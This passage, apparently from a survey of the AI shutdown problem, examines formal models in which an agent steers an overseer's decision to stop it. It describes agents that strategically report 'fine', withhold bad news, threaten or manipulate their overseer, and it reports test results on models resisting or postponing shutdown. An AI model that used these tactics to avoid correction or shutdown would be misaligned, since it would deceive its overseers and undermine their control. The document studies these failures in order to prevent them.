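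Collina and colleagues analyze several AIs with different goals competing to advise one human. If some weighted mix of the AIs' goals comes close to the human's goal, competition can serve the human about as well as a perfectly aligned adviser. Adding more agents that all want to keep running, or one that always wants a stop, wouldn't meet this condition, because no mix of those goals depends on whether the agent is harmful.

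### An overseer who takes messages at face value

So far the overseer has known what the agent wants and has reasoned correctly about it. An overseer who believes "fine" lets the agent run every time, so the probability of a press is 0 and the overseer's average payoff is −0.2. In this example, only this overseer does worse with the messages than without them, since a rational overseer can always ignore the agent and get 0.

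| How the agent communicates | Probability of a press | Probability that a harmful agent runs | Overseer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message, or cheap talk | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A log it can withhold but not fake | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A binding policy it chose itself | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0 |
| "Fine", taken at face value | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

In experiments reviewed in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), people trusted messages too much even when they knew what the sender stood to gain, and human senders revealed more than theory predicts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* adds that some receivers instead discount information too strongly. An AI sender might also be more honest than would maximize its payoff. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests this by comparing language models' messages with the theoretical prediction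 when the stated payoff rewards vagueness.

### Whether honest reporting counts as influence

Many people would say that an agent that tells the overseer the truth isn't influencing them in any sense worth preventing, and the example supports this view. Honest reporting lowers the probability of a press from 1 to 0.3, a large d, but it is worth 0.7 to the overseer. A rule against changing the probability of a press would forbid such reporting.

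Such a rule would also forbid honest reporting when the agent does not benefit from it. If the chance of harm is 0.2, the overseer lets the agent run by default, and honest reporting raises the probability of a press from 0 to 0.2. The same policy of honest reporting can therefore look like preventing a press or causing one, depending on what the overseer would do by default.

To express the difference, a model needs a fact that determines which decision is right, and an overseer whose beliefs about that fact respond to the agent's messages. It must also evaluate whole policies, because an agent that reports only good news never says anything false but is dishonest in withholding bad news. The policy must include what the agent decides to find out, as the example of the agent that chose the weak safety test shows.

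The model then needs a standard of comparison. One standard is that the overseer should be no worse off than without any messages. The 7/9 policy meets it, even though the overseer allows harm in 23 per cent of all runs. A stricter standard is that the overseer should do as well as if they knew what the agent knows. Honest reporting meets this one, but the 7/9 policy falls short by 0.7.

The stricter standard seems better, but applying it requires knowing how much each outcome is worth to the overseer, and a shutdown button was supposed to protect people when designers had got those values wrong. The standard also can't require the agent to report everything, since an overseer with limited time may decide better from a good summary than from a full record.

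Exempting honest reports from a ban on influencing the overseer carries further risks. An agent that values continuing to run will tell the truth when the truth helps it, as the safe agent with the log does, so its honest reports are no evidence of what it would do with bad news it could hide. The designer also has to define "honest", and the agent can then search for misleading messages that fit the definition, as it can under a penalty for deception. Still, banning every message that changes the probability of the overseer pressing the shutdown button would remove all the benefit of being informed. The exemption is worth having where someone can check the reports independently, but it is risky where the agent is the only source.

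### How persuasive language models are

Whether a real overseer is closer to the sceptic or to the believer is an empirical question. The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from people who weren't overseeing anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which persuaders tried to change the views of 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The control group instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

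The AI systems moved people about 14 points more than the control conversation did. In the first experiment, they outperformed ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers by 5.6, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. In the third experiment, they outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

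Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The gain in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

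The likely reason is the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. The average number of claims in each condition accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, and the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

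The persuasion also affected behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. But among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months.

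These results can't be used as a value for d. The participants were volunteers judging political positions, with little at stake and no records to check, whereas an overseer may have logs, training and a reason to be suspicious. The AI systems were told to persuade, so the experiments measure how well they can persuade, not whether an agent would choose to. It matters less for shutdown than for politics that persuasion fades, because an agent may only need the overseer to delay for a few hours.

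The finding about accuracy is the most worrying for oversight. In the models, scepticism protects the overseer because they know how a lie would look, but these participants mostly couldn't recognise one. The experiments support capping the length and speed of an agent's reports as an easy precaution. A cap would also reduce how much true information the overseer receives, so it makes more sense for an agent's arguments in favour of continuing than for its warnings.

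### What shutdown tests measure

The blackmail scenario of Lynch and colleagues (2025) is closer to the shutdown problem, because the model acted while the supervisor could still change the decision. It shows that a model may try to influence a shutdown decision without instructions to do so. It doesn't show how effective such attempts are, because the supervisor was fictional and nobody had to decide whether to give in. Thorstad notes that the researchers accept that assessments of this kind are very limited.

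The maths experiment by Schlatter and colleagues gave models no person to talk to, so it measured tampering with a shutdown mechanism. Thorstad reports that in retests by the Google DeepMind team, the resistance disappeared when models were told that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An agent trying to preserve itself should have resisted more, which suggests that the models had resisted because they misjudged which instruction took priority, at least in this task.

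*ShutdownMod* is the broadest of these tests, with seven models and 63,000 trials on coding tasks and recorded developer sessions. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one coding benchmark, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in the developer sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, at 11.7 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent throughout.

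Those rates depend on the models being able to verify the request. When the researchers removed the signature check and the instructions that came with it, Qwen's rate on the second benchmark rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Without the check, some models also stopped when they shouldn't have. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers had planted in files and query results.

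Some of the refusals resemble persuasion. In the developer sessions, 70.5 per cent of non-compliant responses formally postponed or rejected the shutdown, often with a reason. Kimi K3, for example, verified a request and then asked for a delay because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". A human operator might find that convincing and let it finish. No operator reads the reason in this test, so the response counts as non-compliance, and the test does not measure whether the argument would have worked.

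*ShutdownMod* recommends tests that let agents influence whether and when a shutdown request arrives, to cover attempts to prevent one. For example, it suggests placing the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could tamper with it. Testing influence by words alone would require someone in the overseer's role who reads the agent's reports and then decides whether to press the shutdown button, and some runs would have to be secretly harmful. Researchers would have to count presses separately for harmful and safe runs, because an honest agent and one that asks to be stopped in the wrong runs can produce the same total.

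## Requiring that the human can judge well and is obeyed

A designer who can't remove every reason to influence the overseer can instead require that the overseer ask for a stop when one is needed and that the agent then stop. Carey and Everitt turn this requirement into conditions on the agent's behavior and its consequences. The conditions don't mention the agent's aims, so an agent that would rather keep running can still meet them.

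### The definitions

Let x be everything the human has seen when they decide whether to request shutdown, including the agent's messages. Let U be the utility the human gets from what the agent actually does, and U_stop the utility they would get if it stopped at that point. Zero is a neutral outcome. The three conditions are:

- **Obedience:** P(the agent stops | do(request)) = 1.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | x] < E[U_stop | x], the human requests shutdown.
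- **Caution:** E[U_stop] ≥ 0.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, it is cautious, and the human is vigilant with probability 1 when the agent follows it.

Obedience is defined with the do-operator, so it covers even requests that would never occur without an intervention. A weaker version, weak shutdown instructability, only requires the agent to stop after requests that do occur. An agent that leaves a subagent running has not obeyed.

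A human violates vigilance only by failing to request shutdown, so one who requests it every time is vigilant, even if this ends many good runs. The expected values are the correct ones given x and the agent's actual policy, including its later actions, so a human who sincerely believes a false report can fail to be vigilant. A human who knows more about the agent's plans can stay vigilant with fewer requests.

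Caution deals with agents that make themselves indispensable. A cautious agent arranges its work so that stopping it does no harm on average.

Instructability depends on both the agent and the human. The same reports from an agent might keep a careful engineer vigilant but mislead a tired one, so a laboratory can't certify an agent as instructable without saying who will oversee it.

### Why the human is no worse off than after a shutdown

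Suppose an instructable policy sometimes leads to an x at which continuing is worse for the human than stopping, so that E[U | x] < E[U_stop | x]. The human is vigilant, so they request shutdown whenever they see x, and the agent is obedient, so it stops. The human then gets U_stop, so the two expected values are equal, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore E[U | x] ≥ E[U_stop | x] for every x that can occur.

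Averaging over x gives

E[U] ≥ E[U_stop].

On average, the human does at least as well as if the agent had stopped every time. Caution means that always stopping would give an expected utility of at least 0, so E[U] ≥ 0. Carey and Everitt call such a policy beneficial.

The guarantee is only a minimum. The chatbot that leaves the human alone and obeys is instructable and gives the human 0.5, but an agent whose overseer always stops it can also be instructable, and it gives the human 0.

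### Stopping at the right time without a request

Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define shutdown alignment, which doesn't depend on whether the human requests shutdown. A shutdown-aligned agent stops with probability 1 if E[U | x] < E[U_stop | x]. Every instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and a cautious shutdown-aligned policy is also beneficial.

A chatbot can be shutdown aligned without obeying the human or protecting their judgment. One such chatbot manipulates the human into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It is shutdown aligned because it stops exactly when stopping is better, and it gives the human 0.5, the same as the honest chatbot.

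The two chatbots differ in what happens if the human changes their mind. The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner called an agent non-obstructive if it passes a test of this kind. In Carey and Everitt's version, the designer changes the human's values and, if need be, how they decide whether to request shutdown. The policy is non-obstructive if the human still does at least as well as they would after a shutdown. If the chatbot's user comes to care only about being obeyed, Carey and Everitt calculate that the manipulative chatbot gives them −1, while shutting down would give them 0.

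They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance, meaning that the human stays vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. The proof that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction is short. Changing what the human values, or when they ask, doesn't change how the agent reacts to a request that somebody sets from outside, so the agent is still obedient. The human is still vigilant by assumption, so by the argument above they do at least as well as after a shutdown.

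For the other half, suppose the agent ignores a request in one run out of a thousand. If we give the human new values on which each ignored request loses them 10,000, those runs lower the average by 10. A large enough loss would make the agent do worse on average than shutting down. The same construction works for a lapse in vigilance.

The definition requires certainty because any exception can matter enormously to a human with the right values. No real overseer meets this standard. The theorem omits caution, so an indispensable agent can be non-obstructive.

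A shutdown-aligned agent has to be weakly instructable if it is cautious, doesn't stop every time, can bring about its own shutdown, and is uncertain about the human's values. Here, uncertainty means that the agent can't rule out that stopping is better whenever the human has asked it to stop, or may have failed to ask when they should have. Such an agent can stop at the right times only by letting the human make a sound request and following it.

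### When the earlier proposals meet the definition

Carey and Everitt use the definition to test three earlier proposals. Utility indifference, with a large enough penalty for running on after a request, gives a weakly instructable policy under four conditions:

- whatever the agent does first, when it plans as if nobody will request shutdown, the human remains vigilant;
- after any such first action, the agent is still able to obey;
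- every policy leaves some chance of a request and some chance of no request;
- stopping does no harm on average under any policy.

Causal indifference requires weaker assumptions, because the agent prepares for either decision the human might make. It gives full instructability if an obedient policy exists and the policies that score best are cautious and keep the human vigilant.

In both results, the human's vigilance is an assumption, because removing the gain from changing the request does nothing to make the request right.

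Carey and Everitt prove that an agent built by cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is shutdown aligned if it can work out the human's values from what it observes, can control whether it stops, knows what the human has seen, and is never asked to stop unnecessarily. The last condition rules out the overcautious overseer whom the agent preferred to bypass in the off-switch game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, as the off-switch paper did, that an agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to stop.

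In Carey and Everitt's counterexample to CIRL, the agent can influence what the human says. A human prefers one of three actions, each equally likely, and tells the agent which. If the agent manipulates them, they name the next action instead, or the first if they prefer the last. An agent that knows this can manipulate the human, work out their real preference from the answer and take the right action. Manipulation also brings some benefit of its own in these models, so the agent gets more this way than the 2/3 it would get by leaving the human alone and doing as they say.

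In a second model, manipulation affects the human's report differently. The paper describes this human as always accurate, but the policy it presents as best suits a human whose report moves down by one. An agent that expects the first kind of human and meets the second takes the wrong action and earns −2/3, less than the 0 it would get by shutting down. Simple obedience earns 2/3 with either human.

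If manipulation adds 0.1 when the agent has the right model, the agent prefers manipulation to obedience only when it is at least 93 per cent confident that its model is right. The example is therefore a problem of overconfidence, like Carey's earlier ones. It is a strong example because the agent destroys the accurate report that would have made its model of the human unnecessary.

### Building the conditions into the objective

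Since none of these methods guarantees instructability, Carey and Everitt propose requiring it directly. The agent maximises any objective R, but only over policies that satisfy

P(human is vigilant) = 1, P(agent stops | do(request)) = 1, and E[U_stop] ≥ 0.

If any policy meets the constraints, the agent picks one that does, so it is instructable by definition.

Vigilance and caution both depend on U, the human's true utility. A designer who could write U down could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need of a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the utility function, so a method that needs the correct one doesn't solve the problem.

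Suggested approximations include having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, looking inside the agent for signs of lying, and penalizing large or irreversible effects as a substitute for caution. The definition gives these methods a precise but strict target, since it requires vigilance with probability 1. An agent can obey without knowing human values, but the designer still has to specify what counts as stopping. Cutting the agent's power may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work to other agents.

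### The persuasive agent passes

The persuasion example from the previous section is a harder test of the definition, because the human there reasons perfectly. The calculations below apply Carey and Everitt's definitions to that example and don't appear in their paper. They concern the agent that always reports "fine" when it is safe. When it is harmful, it reports "fine" in seven out of nine cases and admits the harm in the other two.

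After "fine", continuing and stopping are worth the same to the overseer, so vigilance doesn't require a shutdown request. After an admission, the overseer requests shutdown and the agent stops. Stopping is always worth 0, so the agent is cautious. The policy is therefore shutdown instructable, although it cuts the probability of a shutdown request from 1 to about 0.07 and lets a harmful agent run in 23 per cent of cases. This result doesn't depend on the tie, since the version that reports "fine" in three-quarters of harmful cases is also shutdown instructable.

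Even constrained optimisation with the correct U leads to this policy. Suppose R is 1 if the agent runs and 0 if it doesn't, and the overseer lets it run after "fine". The agent gains each time it reports "fine" when harmful, but the vigilance constraint limits it to doing so seven times in nine. In the persuasion model, the agent needed a binding commitment to stay at that limit. Here the constraint replaces that commitment, and the overseer again averages 0.

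Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This is true of any lie that works because the overseer trusts it too much. An agent that always reports "fine" to an overseer who believes it doesn't ensure vigilance, because continuing after "fine" is worth −0.2 and the overseer doesn't ask it to stop. The claim is not true in general of withheld information. If the chance of harm is 0.2, an overseer who hears nothing correctly expects a value of 0.2 from letting the agent run. An agent that knows it is harmful can then avoid shutdown by staying silent, even though the overseer is vigilant given what they have seen.

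A cautious agent can also threaten the human, because caution only requires stopping to be worth at least 0 on average. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten the agent does work worth 1 to the human, whether or not they stop it afterwards. In the tenth, it makes stopping worth −8 to the human and letting it continue worth −7. Stopping is worth 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 on average, so the agent is cautious. In the tenth run, a vigilant human lets the agent continue, because −7 is better than −8. Requiring E[U_stop | x] ≥ 0 for every x would exclude this case.

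To exclude the persuasive policy, the definition would have to judge the request by what the agent knows as well. Let y be everything the agent has observed. The stronger condition is that the human requests shutdown whenever

E[U | x, y] < E[U_stop | x, y].

| What the agent reports | Vigilant on the overseer's information | Vigilant on both sides' information | Overseer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
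| Nothing | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| The truth | Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| "Fine" in 7 of 9 harmful cases | Yes | No | 0 |
| Always "fine", to a believer | No | No | −0.2 |

This condition still allows unnecessary requests. In the first row, the overseer hears nothing and stops every run, including the safe ones, yet still counts as vigilant. To secure the 0.7, the designer would also have to limit unnecessary requests. An agent could meet the stronger condition by choosing not to find out whether it is harmful, so the condition would need to cover what the agent could easily have learned. Like the original, the stronger condition requires designers to know U.

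### Influence the definition leaves alone

Carey and Everitt accept that an instructable agent can still influence the human's mood, preferences, or instructions about matters other than shutdown. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human doesn't stop it because they are better off on balance. In general, the good the agent does has to outweigh the harm of its manipulation, so a more useful agent can do more of this harm without being stopped.

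More computing power could make the agent harder to judge later, though this harm would count only as far as it lowers the human's expected utility. Holtman describes a related risk in agents whose goals people can amend while the agents are running. Such an agent has an incentive to persuade people to make amendments that remove obstacles to a higher score, and some of these amendments may be dangerous.

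An instructable agent may also manipulate the human into being vigilant, as long as other good acts make up for it. It could frighten an inattentive overseer into watching closely, or into stopping it every time. Soares and colleagues require that the agent have no incentive to cause a press of the shutdown button. Instructability has no such requirement, because vigilance only rules out requesting shutdown too rarely.

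### Safety requirements ranked above the task

Nayebi's scheme puts rewards for safe conduct into the agent's own objective and assumes vigilance only to show that the human benefits. The agent proposes an act and sends a message, and its utility is a weighted sum of five parts:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch:** a penalty for changing how likely the switch is to work.
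3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. **The task:** ordinary reward, limited to values between −B and B.

Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy always waits, preserves the switch, says nothing false and has the least possible impact, and only then pursues the task. For example, if B is 1 and the smallest impact penalty that can occur is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet the conditions. A lie moves the truthfulness part from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 12. It could improve the low-impact part by at most 5 and the task part by at most 2, so lying never raises the total.

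The guarantee weakens gradually if the agent learns these parts imperfectly. With the same weights, the probability that it acts without permission, lies or has avoidable impact is at most 3.2 times the total error, which is the agent's shortfall in planning plus four times the largest error in the learned utility. If the total error is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 per cent.

A true report that omits the harm is not one of these failures, because a message counts as truthful if it is true of the world and of what the agent has observed, and saying nothing also counts. Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that a truthful message can leave out crucial information, and relies on the low-impact part to prevent irreversible acts that the human hasn't approved. In the last step of the proof, the agent picks from the remaining truthful, low-impact messages the one with the highest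 expected task reward, given how each would affect the human's answer. It may therefore choose true statements for their effect on the shutdown decision.

How much truthfulness matters depends on the task reward and on what the overseer does by default. If the reward matches the human's interests, a harmful agent does best to say that it is harmful. If the reward is wrong and gives the agent 1 for running, the truthfulness rule means that the agent can withhold evidence in its messages but not fake it, as with the log in the previous section. Truthfulness therefore protects the overseer best if they demand a direct answer and stop any agent that doesn't give one.

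Nayebi's February 2026 version makes the low-impact part more specific. One new term concerns the probability of entering shutdown at the next step if the agent does nothing. Nayebi describes it as penalising any change the agent causes in the probability of a press, but the formula takes the highest probability over everything the people and the environment might do. Locking the overseer out of the room lowers that maximum, but talking them out of pressing leaves it unchanged because they still could press, so the agent is not penalised for persuading them. If the formula used the overseer's actual probability of pressing instead, it would penalise honest reports as well. Another new term penalises the agent for changing its own values or getting a human to change them, which deals directly with the amendments that worried Holtman.

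For tasks with many steps, Nayebi adds a running total of how much control people have lost. Each action raises the total by an amount the designer sets. Messages are a separate part of the agent's move and have no such amount, so a long series of reassuring reports doesn't raise the total unless the designer treats sending them as an action.

Nayebi also shows that meeting Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good result. In his example, an obedient, truthful agent proposes an act worth −2, and an overseer who approves everything allows it, although shutting down would be worth −1. To prove that the human benefits, he assumes a vigilant human and a cautious setting, then applies Carey and Everitt's result. The scheme doesn't specify how an overseer becomes vigilant, though its ban on lying removes one obstacle.

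### Definitions based on what the agent intends

Soares and colleagues wrote that a corrigible agent must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, which is a condition on the agent's intentions. Carey and Everitt chose a definition based on behaviour because people can test it without seeing the agent's internals or assuming anything about its design. A year later, Everitt and other colleagues defined intention for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

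An agent intentionally causes an outcome if some other policy would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. The outcome must also include no more than is needed for this to hold, which excludes side effects. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, because he would no longer want the fire if the payment were guaranteed. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because guaranteeing its loss would not make him want the fire any less.

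The persuasive agent gets 0.933 from its policy and would get 0.7 from honest reporting. If the overseer were certain to let it run in the harmful cases where it now reports "fine", honest reporting would also get 0.7 + 0.233 = 0.933. So the agent intends the overseer to let it run in those cases. By the same test, an honest agent intends the overseer to let it run when it is safe, since otherwise it could just as well say nothing. Intending to influence the decision therefore doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest advice.

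The two agents differ in what the overseer comes to believe. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as intentionally causing a decision by someone who has a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Its definitions refer only to behaviour, and an overseer who lets a harmful agent run after "fine" acts as they would if they knew it was safe. It is therefore reasonable to count this as a false belief, although they still put the chance of harm at 0.25. In a similar example from the paper, one side in a war may be weak without its opponent knowing, and the opponent's best policy is to attack only if it sees a retreat. When a weak side holds its ground, the opponent reasons correctly but still ends up with a false belief. On this reading, the persuasive agent deceives the overseer in the 23 per cent of cases where it runs while harmful, and the honest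 agent never does.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that the requirement of intent excludes accidental misleading, which is a drawback. An agent that leaves its doubts out of a report because it earns a bonus for brevity would write the same report if the overseer's decision were fixed, so it doesn't count as deceiving them. It can also pass the vigilance test if the remaining information favours letting it run. A vigilance test based on both the agent's and the overseer's information would catch the omission whatever the reason for it.

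A designer can test what an agent intends without looking inside it, by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* applies this test to GPT-4. A user who thinks they are having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin, and the model tells them to call for emergency help. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, the model answers the question about aspirin, so it intended to get the user help. To apply the test to shutdown, a researcher could tell an agent that the overseer has already decided to let it continue, then check whether its report now includes doubts it had left out before.

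Such a change would be evidence that the agent intended to influence the overseer, but the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied literally, the definition implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make it. More likely, the added sentence made the model recognize that the text was about making an explosive. An agent that learns the decision is already the one it wanted might likewise change its report for some reason other than having achieved its aim.

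## Agents with no preference over how long they run, and agents rewarded for accepting updates

Under Thornley's Second Theorem, an agent with complete preferences nearly always has a preference between running on and stopping, because good or bad news about its work is enough to create one. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents with incomplete preferences, so that no such news creates a preference. He offers this as a third line of defence, in case designers fail to build agents that do what people want and also fail to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent reliably averse to resisting shutdown would have to know that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't.

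### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's condition doesn't mention human preferences at all. Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of runs of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random. Under POST, the agent that discovers facts has no preference in any of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, but it still prefers five facts to four among runs of the same length. A person undecided between careers in law and music would choose one if its salary were high enough, but no improvement gives a POST agent a preference between runs of different lengths.

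Some philosophers object that a trader could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades until it pays for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley replies that the agent can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

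### Why the agent won't pay to persuade

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between runs of different lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because a capable agent in the real world never chooses between one certain length and another. Whatever it does, it assigns some probability to every length, since an agent that ruled a length out completely could never learn that it was wrong. Resisting and allowing shutdown therefore lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities, and POST lets the agent prefer one to the other.

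To determine what the agent prefers, Thornley adds a principle called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, which says that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give something up to change their probabilities. If an ice cream shop offered you a free cone, with the flavour decided by a wheel, and you had no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley expects competent agents to behave similarly, partly because training would discourage them from wasting a user's money on changes the user doesn't care about.

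Together, these conditions imply what he calls Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another at every possible run length and better at some length, the agent always chooses it, regardless of how likely each option makes each length.

Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and can spend its first hour arguing with its operators. The numbers are Thornley's, though he doesn't specify how the agent resists. If it doesn't argue, it makes 1 paperclip in that hour, then has a 0.9 chance of being stopped and a 0.1 chance of running on to make 2 more. If it argues, it loses the first paperclip, but the chance of running on rises to 0.9. Its expected output is

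without arguing: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

with arguing: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

An ordinary paperclip maximiser would argue against being shut down, because a longer run lets it make more paperclips. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each run length. If it doesn't argue, it makes 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the run is short, and 3 instead of 2 if the run is long, so it never argues. Its goal is no better than the maximiser's, and the result does not require a definition of manipulation.

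Thornley proves that neutral agents don't resist shutdown when, for every way of resisting, they have a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every run length and better at one. This condition holds for any effort spent purely on persuading the overseer to let the agent run.

With a few more conditions, POST also implies Neutrality+, which covers choices where one option is better at some lengths and worse at others. For each option, the agent adds up the expected utility at each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is, and it prefers the option with the larger total. The agent acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of being stopped at any moment.

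### Training agents to choose a length at random

The training method, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories or DReST, puts an agent through a series of runs in environments that look identical. The agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose earlier, and each repetition of a length lowers the reward. In run number i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

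Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run in eight of its first ten attempts. On the eleventh, the exponent is 8 − 5 = 3 for the long run and 2 − 5 = −3 for the short one, so the agent's reward is multiplied by 0.73 if it chooses the long run and by 1.37 if it chooses the short one. If the agent could remember its choices, it would do best to alternate. Because it can't, it does best to choose each length half the time. Dividing by m also means that the agent doesn't get more reward for a long run just because more coins are available, although it still gets less for leaving coins behind.

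Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced two measures of success. Let P(l) be the probability that the agent's run has length l, and C the value of the coins it collects. Then

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × E[C | l] / (the highest possible E[C | l]),

with both sums taken over the available lengths. For two lengths, this Neutrality score is 1 when the agent chooses each half the time and 0 when it always chooses the same one. A split of 79 to 21 scores about 0.74. An agent scores 1 on Usefulness if it collects as much as it can for whatever length it has chosen. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policies under DReST score the maximum on both measures, and simple agents learned to do well on both. But each agent trained in only one gridworld, a small grid of cells that it crosses one step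 at a time, so the experiment couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new situations.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this with neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their grids measured up to 5 by 5 cells and contained walls, coins and a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown comes after two steps, or press the button to gain a third step and reach a coin worth 4 instead. They separated the training designs from the test designs before adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies, so no agent had seen any version of a test grid. They used 976 grids for training, 96 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test.

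Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared them with agents whose reward was each coin's value. On the test grids, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on Neutrality, while the ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents also scored higher on Usefulness, at 0.74 under both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from fitting its training too closely.

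Cullen and colleagues also described grids like these in words to a language model, which learned to choose almost evenly between the best short run and the best long one. An expanded version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used office tasks, such as writing a policy memo, and fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run 99.5 per cent of the time and Llama 79 per cent. Afterwards, both chose it about half the time on new kinds of task and almost never picked the worse result for a given length.

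A harder test checked whether models trained on choices between guaranteed run lengths would also refuse to accept lower scores to change the probability of each length. In one prompt, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown, when the draft would score 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a later one, when it would score 9. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score at each length.

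DReST training roughly halved the average probability of paying. Qwen's dropped from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's, which had started lower at 0.42, dropped to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the model's most likely answer fell from 59 to 0.6 per cent for Qwen and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama. This is good evidence that the training generalises, since the models had never seen a choice between probabilities. But a fully neutral model would never pay, and the prompts state the costs and probabilities in plain numbers. The prompts also involve no overseer, so the results don't show what these models would write to someone deciding whether to stop them.

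### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that people often want an agent to run for longer because it could do more good. He imagines a gridworld with two coins, where a run lasts two steps and pressing a button adds three more, enough to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button every time, while a neutral one presses it half the time. If the coins are worth 2 and 4 and the short run reaches only the first, the ordinary agent collects 6 and the neutral one averages 4. If the second coin is worth 400, the ordinary agent collects 402 and the neutral one averages 202. Both agents score 1 on Usefulness in each case, because the measure compares an agent only with others whose runs are equally long.

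He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they should never pay tax, because if they end up in jail they will wish they had kept the money, and if they don't they will be glad they kept it. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent makes the most of each possible run length without considering that it could choose the longer one.

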